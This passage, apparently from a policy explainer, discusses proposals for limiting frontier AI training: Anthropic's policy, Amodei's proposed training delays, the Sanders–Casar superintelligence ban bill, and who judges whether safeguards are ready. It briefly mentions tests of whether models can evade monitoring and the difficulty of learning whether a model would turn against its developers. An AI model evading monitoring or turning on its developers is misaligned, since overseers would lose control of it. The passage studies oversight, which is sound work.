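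Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Developers could adopt nearly all of this alongside a perplexity limit, so the two companies are arguing mostly about measurement. Neither has said how long it would wait at a limit if the safeguards took years.

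Legislation could bind companies that refuse to join. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. By November, Amodei also wanted to block the training of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. That would be long enough for testing, but not for building a secure data centre.

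The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban is broad enough to cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Under a prohibition, officials would not have to decide whether the safeguards for a superintelligent system are good enough, but they would still have to decide which systems the ban covers.

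### Who decides that the safeguards are ready?

Under any rule short of a ban, someone has to decide when training can begin. The standard in Anthropic's policy is a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and thezvi asks who would judge its strength. At present each company would judge its own argument, and he wouldn't trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do so even if he trusted Anthropic. He also sees a danger in letting a government decide, because it could use a veto over new models as leverage for unrelated demands.

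Anthropic has added some internal checks. Williams and Freund report that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the company goes ahead partly because others are creating similar risks anyway. An outside party also reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though a company can follow every procedure and still be wrong about the risk.

Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and wants authorities to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms of the company by listing sacrifices it had made for safety, such as delaying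 Mythos. Those sacrifices are a reason to think well of Anthropic's intentions, but an outside judge would still need the power to overrule the company.

Some safeguards would be easier to judge than others. Attack exercises like those Nevo proposed could show that a company's weights weren't yet secure. Testers have no equally direct way to find out whether a model would turn against its developers if it had the chance.
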